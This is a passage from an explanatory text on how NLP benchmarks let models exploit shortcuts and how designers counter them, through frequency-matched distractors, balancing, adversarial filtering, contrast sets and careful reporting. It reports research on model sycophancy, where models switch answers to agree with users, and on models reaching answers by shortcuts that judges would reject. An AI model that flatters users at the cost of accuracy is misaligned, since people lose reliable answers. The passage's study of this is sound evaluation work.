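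Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say they could not solve a problem. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of problems with answers that were both correct and judged valid fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers the judges would have rejected anyway. The rest was lost apparently because the instructions led the models to give up on some problems they could have solved properly.

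This kind of audit makes sense only for problems meant to test whether a model can derive the answer. When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their judge on general knowledge questions, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions because the models had recalled the answers, which is what those questions are meant to test.

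## Building test sets that resist shortcuts

Designers can prevent many shortcuts while building a benchmark. They can choose the wrong answers more carefully, balance or filter the items, or write sets of items that differ in only one respect. Each method leaves some shortcuts in place, and several add new ones.

### Wrong answers as common as the right ones

In a multiple-choice test, the frequency of the wrong options can change the scores a lot. Chambers and Jurafsky (2010), in *Improving the Use of Pseudo-Words for Evaluating Selectional Preferences*, measured this effect on a test of which nouns fit a verb, as *lunch* fits *eat*. The test needs no human labels because a program takes a verb and its noun from a newspaper article and adds a second noun, and the system has to pick the original. For "This story focuses on the campaign", the system might have to choose between *campaign*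 and *meeting*. Researchers call such a pair a *pseudo-word*.

Chambers and Jurafsky made 6,767 items and chose the added noun in three ways. They took a random noun from a very wide range of frequencies, a random noun from the same frequency band as the original, or the noun ranked just above the original in a frequency list.

| System | Random noun | Same band | Next more common noun |
|---|---|---|---|
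| Counts of each noun with the verb | 91.5% | 89.1% | 79.5% |
| Similarity to nouns seen with the verb | 93.9% | 82.7% | 68.1% |
| Web counts of the two words near each other | 74.3% | 70.4% | 59.4% |

Every system did worse as the wrong noun's frequency came closer to the right noun's, and the ranking also changed. The similarity model beat the simple counts by 2.4 points when the wrong nouns were random, but lost to them by 11.4 points when the two nouns' frequencies were matched most closely.

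Random nouns are easy to reject because the right answers come from running text, where common nouns appear more often, while a random draw gives every noun the same chance. Suppose a text uses one noun 80 times and 20 other nouns once each. The common noun is the right answer in 80% of the items, and in those items its random competitor is always rarer. A rule that picks the more common noun, and guesses when the two are equally common, gets 89.5% of the items right without using the verb.

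Even with the closest match, the wrong noun is never less common than the right one, so a system with the same frequency list could get almost everything right by picking the rarer noun. The differences are usually tiny, and ordinary systems probably can't detect them, but a designer could remove the pattern by choosing the wrong noun at random from just above or just below the right one on the list.

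Chambers and Jurafsky recommend using the noun closest in frequency to the correct one as the wrong option, partly because other researchers can reproduce that choice. They accept that random nouns may be more realistic for some applications, and they ask researchers to state how they chose the wrong options.

Other choices can unintentionally change word frequency. Many earlier studies tested only verb-noun pairs that were missing from the training text. Chambers and Jurafsky found that 24.6% of such pairs contained a rare verb, compared with 4.5% of pairs that did appear in the training text.

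Matching also controls only for the properties the designer chooses to match. SemEval-2020 Task 1 matched its words for frequency, but the answers still correlated with how many senses each word had.

### How far to balance

*Balancing* means adding or removing items until a feature no longer predicts the answer. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a test that asks questions about pictures, such as who is wearing glasses. Its designers paired each question with a second picture for which the answer was different, so the question alone no longer predicted the answer.

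Their main example is a set of four very short reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the standard for a competency problem. But a system can get every item right by memorising the four pairs of words. Such a system would label *not very good* positive because the phrase contains *very good*, and it would have no basis for labelling *good* by itself.

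To remove the remaining shortcuts, a designer could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that continuing this way eventually removes everything worth learning. If a designer balances combinations as long as the longest text, each whole text must appear equally often with every label. In the example, "very good" would have to appear once as a positive review and once as a negative one. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and keep enough of the useful signal.

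Adding longer texts can partly solve this problem. For example, adding "not very good" as a negative review balances the pair *very good* without a false label. More generally, suppose the label depends on whether an odd number of three features are present. If all eight combinations of features are equally common, no single feature or pair gives any information about the label, but all three together determine it. Schwartz and Stanovsky exclude this solution by assuming that balancing is the last step and that nobody can add longer texts.

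Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument also applies mainly to training data. Systems don't have to learn from a test set, so designers can balance it more aggressively as long as its labels remain correct. They suggest spending less effort on large training sets and more on large test sets.

In practice, a test set has too few items to balance every feature that might predict the label. The 28,000 different words in SNLI form about 392 million possible pairs. Most of these never occur, and many of the others are too rare to balance. Designers therefore have to choose which features to balance. Eisenstein suggests concentrating on those that predict the label but shouldn't affect it, such as the food a reviewer is writing about.

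Schwartz and Stanovsky also think some correlations should stay, though not social stereotypes. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation needs such defaults. When even a default is unreliable, they would let systems decline to answer. They gave a version of RoBERTa a review that said only that a film, to the writer's great surprise, had turned out differently than expected. The model had to label the review positive or negative, and it chose positive with 99.99% confidence, probably because of words like *great*. A test could include such items and count "impossible to tell" as the correct answer.

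### Deleting the items a model finds easy

Designers can remove a shortcut without identifying it. In *adversarial filtering*, they use a model to find easy items and delete them. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a large new version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense.

The original challenge consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large" and the same sentence with *small* instead of *large*. The system must decide whether *it* means the trophy or the suitcase. The two sentences have opposite answers, so any rule that ignores the changed word gets exactly one of them right. But some pairs are easy because the changed word is itself a clue. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", the word *predators* points to the lions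 regardless of the rest of the sentence.

For WinoGrande, crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of these and then discarded them. They used the trained model to turn each remaining question into a vector. Their filtering program, AFLite, then worked in rounds:

1. Choose 10,000 items at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from the vectors.
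2. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the other items.
3. Repeat these two steps until there are 64 classifiers, each trained on a different random selection.
4. For each item, calculate the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the 500 items with the highest shares, but only those with a share of at least .75.
6. Start a new round with the remaining items. Stop after a round that deletes fewer than 500 items, or when no more than 10,000 are left.

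In the first round, about 47,000 items remain, so each one is left out of training for about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 40 of those 50 predict its answer correctly, its share of correct predictions is .80 and AFLite may delete it.

The filtered dataset has 12,282 items. The deleted items included twin sentences about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A system can solve both by matching the positive adjective with the positive verb, which Sakaguchi and colleagues consider an unwanted pattern. But a person would also reason that the monkey loves what he finds exciting, so the deleted twins may have tested some common sense.

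AFLite found patterns that a check of single words would have missed. The researchers used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how differently the vectors were distributed for the two answers. The divergence was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after a filter based on single words, and 0.12 after AFLite.

However, AFLite often deleted one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining items had lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. Once an item's twin is gone, a rule that ignores the key word is no longer guaranteed to fail.

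RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa needed nearly 41,000 training items to reach that score, including the ones AFLite had deleted. When it trained on only the 9,248 filtered items, it did no better than chance, but with about 10,000 unfiltered items it scored 74.7%. The filter apparently removed much of what a model could learn from, as one would expect from Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument. They also report that a later model reached 90%, so the filter didn't keep the test hard for long.

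### What filtering rewards

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that filtering against a model rewards systems for being different from that model, even if they are no better. Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 items and keeps only the 200 that a certain model gets wrong:

| System | All 1,000 items | The 200 that remain |
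|---|---|---|
| The model used as the filter | 80% | 0% |
| An improved version that corrects 60 errors and makes no new ones | 86% | 30% |
| An unrelated system whose errors are independent of the filter's | 80% | 80% |

The improved version is the best of the three, but the unrelated system scores much higher than the others on the filtered test because the designer has deleted most of the items it gets wrong.

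Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the filtering model handles negation perfectly, no items about negation will remain, and a later system that can't handle negation won't score any lower for it.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested these concerns on four benchmarks. The study adapted AFLite to filter only the test items and used each of 18 models as the filter. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly all the models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

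The models' ranking changed from one filter to another. Some of this instability is unavoidable, because the scores on MNLI ended up so close together that a few items could change a model's rank. But there was also a clear bias against systems that came from the same pretrained model as the filter. They usually fell several places and never rose.

The filtered sets also contained more items on which human annotators disagreed. Filtering can concentrate mistakes in the labels. Suppose 3% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, and a model gives the true answer 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 items, its answer will differ from the label on 97 correctly labelled items and 27 mislabelled ones. If the designer keeps only these 124 items, the share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 22%.

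Phang and colleagues still think adversarial methods can be useful. They recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, propose strengthening the shortcuts in the training set, rather than filtering them out, and testing models on items where those shortcuts fail. Since a model trained this way can easily learn the shortcuts, a good score is stronger evidence that it learned something else. In their experiments with two models and four datasets, this setup was harder for the models than the original tests, and harder even than test sets written by hand to expose shortcuts.

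### Small edits that reverse the answer

Twin sentences are a simple kind of *contrast set*, a group of nearly identical items with different correct answers. Designers can also make contrast sets by editing the items in an existing test, which researchers call *counterfactual editing*. Bowman and Dahl point to contrast sets published in 2020 by a team led by Matt Gardner, in which experts added items to crowdsourced tests to fill gaps and correct artefacts. The rewritten premises of Srikanth and Rudinger and the mirrored arguments of Niven and Kao rely on the same principle.

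A useful way to score such sets is to count a pair only if a system gets both items right. When there are two possible answers, a system that ignores the edited part gets half the items right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets 25% of the pairs. A system with 80% accuracy on single items could get anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pair.

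An edit that reverses an item's answer can also make the item harder. To keep the suspected shortcut while changing the answer, the editor has to change something else in the item, and the system may fail because of that change rather than the shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* illustrates this with word overlap, the tendency for a hypothesis to follow from a premise that contains the same words.

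HANS is designed to detect this shortcut. All the words of each hypothesis also appear in its premise, whether or not the hypothesis follows. For example, the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't entail it. The study compared results on HANS with those on ordinary MNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. The table gives accuracy on items where the hypothesis does not follow.

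| Model | HANS | MNLI items with high overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Both models were trained on MNLI. Their results on HANS suggest that they depend heavily on word overlap, but RoBERTa's results on MNLI suggest that it hardly does. The study's explanation is that HANS requires a grasp of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like *probably*.

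Unfamiliar grammar can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that didn't understand the sentences would make errors in both directions, but BERT got 99.2% of the HANS items right when the hypothesis did follow. It was evidently answering yes almost every time. Perhaps these models rely on word overlap when they can't handle the grammar. In that case, HANS shows that the shortcut exists but exaggerates how often it matters in ordinary text.

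Bowman and Dahl worry that experts who write an entire test will tend to write about the phenomena they study. They see more promise in having experts improve a broad set of crowdsourced items.

### Adding the missing condition

Some benchmarks compare two conditions that are supposed to differ in only one way. If they differ in two, the designer may need to add a third condition to separate the effects of the two differences. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) does this for SycEval, a benchmark of *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy.

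SycEval compared objections raised before the model answered with objections raised after, and reported that the early ones had more effect. On mathematics questions, it found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, and attributed the gap to timing.

But the wording differed as well. In the mildest version, the late objection says only that the model is wrong. The early objection has to propose an answer, because there is nothing to object to yet. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a late objection that also names an answer:

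| | No answer named | Answer named |
|---|---|---|
| Objection after the model answers | In SycEval | Added in the audit |
| Objection before the model answers | Impossible | In SycEval |

Comparing the two late objections shows the effect of naming an answer, and comparing the early objection with the new late one shows the effect of timing. The next table gives both effects, in percentage points, on how often the model's final answer matched the user's.

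| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The two effects in each row add up to the difference the original comparison would show. The sum is positive in all five rows, so the original design would have made early objections look more persuasive in every case. After the researchers controlled for naming, early objections were less persuasive in three of the five cases.

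Part of the naming effect is unsurprising, since if nobody has mentioned an answer, a model can match it only by luck or by working it out. This doesn't affect the timing comparison, because both objections there name an answer.

Another result supports the researchers' explanation. SycEval uses objections of four strengths, and the two strongest name an answer even when they come late. In the free-answer test with Llama, adding a named answer raised agreement by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weaker strengths but by only a few points at the two stronger.

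The published SycEval figures average over all four strengths and come from other, proprietary models, so Gupta and colleagues don't claim to know how much of that gap was due to naming. The size of the reversal is also uncertain for at least one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their appendix reports its results separately for questions it first answered correctly and questions it first answered wrongly. Averaged over all 82 questions, those results imply a timing effect of about −7 points, not −14.3.

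When Qwen2.5-3B had been right and the user named a wrong answer, it switched to that answer 43.5% of the time after a late objection and 24.6% after an early one. When it had been wrong and the user named the right answer, it switched to it 77.8% of the time after a late objection and 83.1% after an early one. Early objections therefore led to better answers in both cases, which a single agreement rate cannot show.

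Gupta and colleagues found a second confound in the instruction that tells the model how to format its answer for automatic grading. When they moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 multiple-choice questions. A detail like this can therefore change the ranking of models, even if every model gets the same prompt.

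### Rare and invented words

Designers who worry that models have memorised common words can build a test from rarer ones. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, July 2026) does this for Modern Greek, in which nouns, adjectives and verbs take many forms. In each of its 500 items, the model receives a word and must give a particular form, such as the genitive singular of a noun, or a whole set of forms. Models answer every item twice, once by choosing from four options and once by writing the answer.

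The researchers estimated word frequencies from film and television subtitles. Of the 500 words, 224 have a Zipf value of 3 or less, 254 are between 3 and 4, and eight have a value of 4 or more. The other 14 have no value because the relevant forms don't appear in the subtitles.

The dictionary form of a Greek verb, such as the word for "I write" or "I have", can be rare even when the verb is common, so the researchers added up the counts for several basic forms of each verb. Even this total can be misleading, because a model might have memorised the particular form in the question, which may be much rarer than the verb as a whole.

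A large model has probably seen even the rarest words in FreqBLiMP many times, and most words in MORFES are more common than those. A word with a Zipf value of 3 occurs 1,000 times per billion words, but if those occurrences were spread over a hundred forms, the average form would occur only ten times, and some would not occur at all.

Here are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Choosing the form | Writing it, per form | Writing it, per item |
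|---|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.8% | 72.0% | 63.0% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 83.6% | 38.5% | 36.0% |
| Meltemi-7B | 76.8% | 9.4% | 13.6% |

EuroLLM was slightly better than Qwen at choosing Greek forms but far worse at writing them, so a multiple-choice test alone would have misranked them for anyone who needs a model to write Greek. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because half of the items require a whole set of forms and count as correct only if every form is right. A model that got 90% of forms right, with independent errors, would complete a set of six only 53% of the time. But EuroLLM also scored low on individual forms.

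The team that built the benchmark also developed the leading model, Sophea-Genesis-1. They kept the 500 words out of the training data for Greek inflection, but they knew which skills the test would measure. The differences among other developers' models are therefore better evidence of what the test can distinguish.

Unlike FreqBLiMP, MORFES can't show whether models do better on common words, because it has only eight of them. Common words are sometimes unavoidable. Most of the eight are irregular verbs like *be* and *have*, because a language's most irregular verbs are often among its most common.

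Invented words are a stronger safeguard, since no model can have memorised their forms. But word frequency can still affect the results. Perros and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which language models had to inflect invented words and sometimes gave the form of a common real word instead. Such an error might mean that the model treated the invented word as a misspelling, rather than that it had not learned the rule.

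People may not know rare words either, as the FreqBLiMP results showed. A designer who uses rare words should therefore also give the test to people and include common words that follow the same rules.

### What a benchmark paper should report

Readers can judge a score only if they know what simpler methods would achieve. A benchmark paper should therefore report chance accuracy, the score of a frequency rule, and the score of a system that sees only part of each item. It should also report accuracy separately for items the frequency rule gets right and items it gets wrong.

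Suppose a test has 2,000 yes-or-no items, and the frequency rule is right on exactly half of them. Two systems both score 82%:

| | Items | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 2,000 | 82% ± 1.7 | 82% ± 1.7 |
| Frequency rule is right | 1,000 | 88% ± 2.0 | 96% ± 1.2 |
| Frequency rule is wrong | 1,000 | 76% ± 2.6 | 68% ± 2.9 |

The overall scores are identical, but System B's accuracy depends much more on whether frequency favors the correct answer. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of items. This formula assumes independent items. If the test contains twins or edited copies, the interval should be calculated from whole groups.

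Designers need to plan the size of each subset as well as the whole test. At 60% accuracy, a margin of error of 3 percentage points requires about 1,000 items. If the frequency rule is wrong on only a tenth of the items people naturally write, the designer must either collect 10,000 items to get 1,000 where it is wrong, or deliberately look for more of those items.

Comparing very good systems takes far more data. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They calculate that 500,000 items with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million.

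For benchmarks that score by correlation, the paper should report how the gold labels correlate with frequency, length, number of senses and any other surface variable that might matter. It should give the same correlations for each system's output, along with the partial correlations. It should also name the corpus used for the frequencies and state whether they were log-transformed, because the SemEval-2020 baseline did not show a correlation that would have been visible with log frequencies.

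Readers need to know how a test set's authors chose the wrong options, which model they used as a filter, how many items it removed, and how well annotators agreed on those that remained. For tests that use prompts, the authors should publish the full text of every condition, so that others can check whether two conditions differ only as intended. They should also release each system's answer to every item, so that other researchers can test for shortcuts the authors didn't think of without rerunning the systems.
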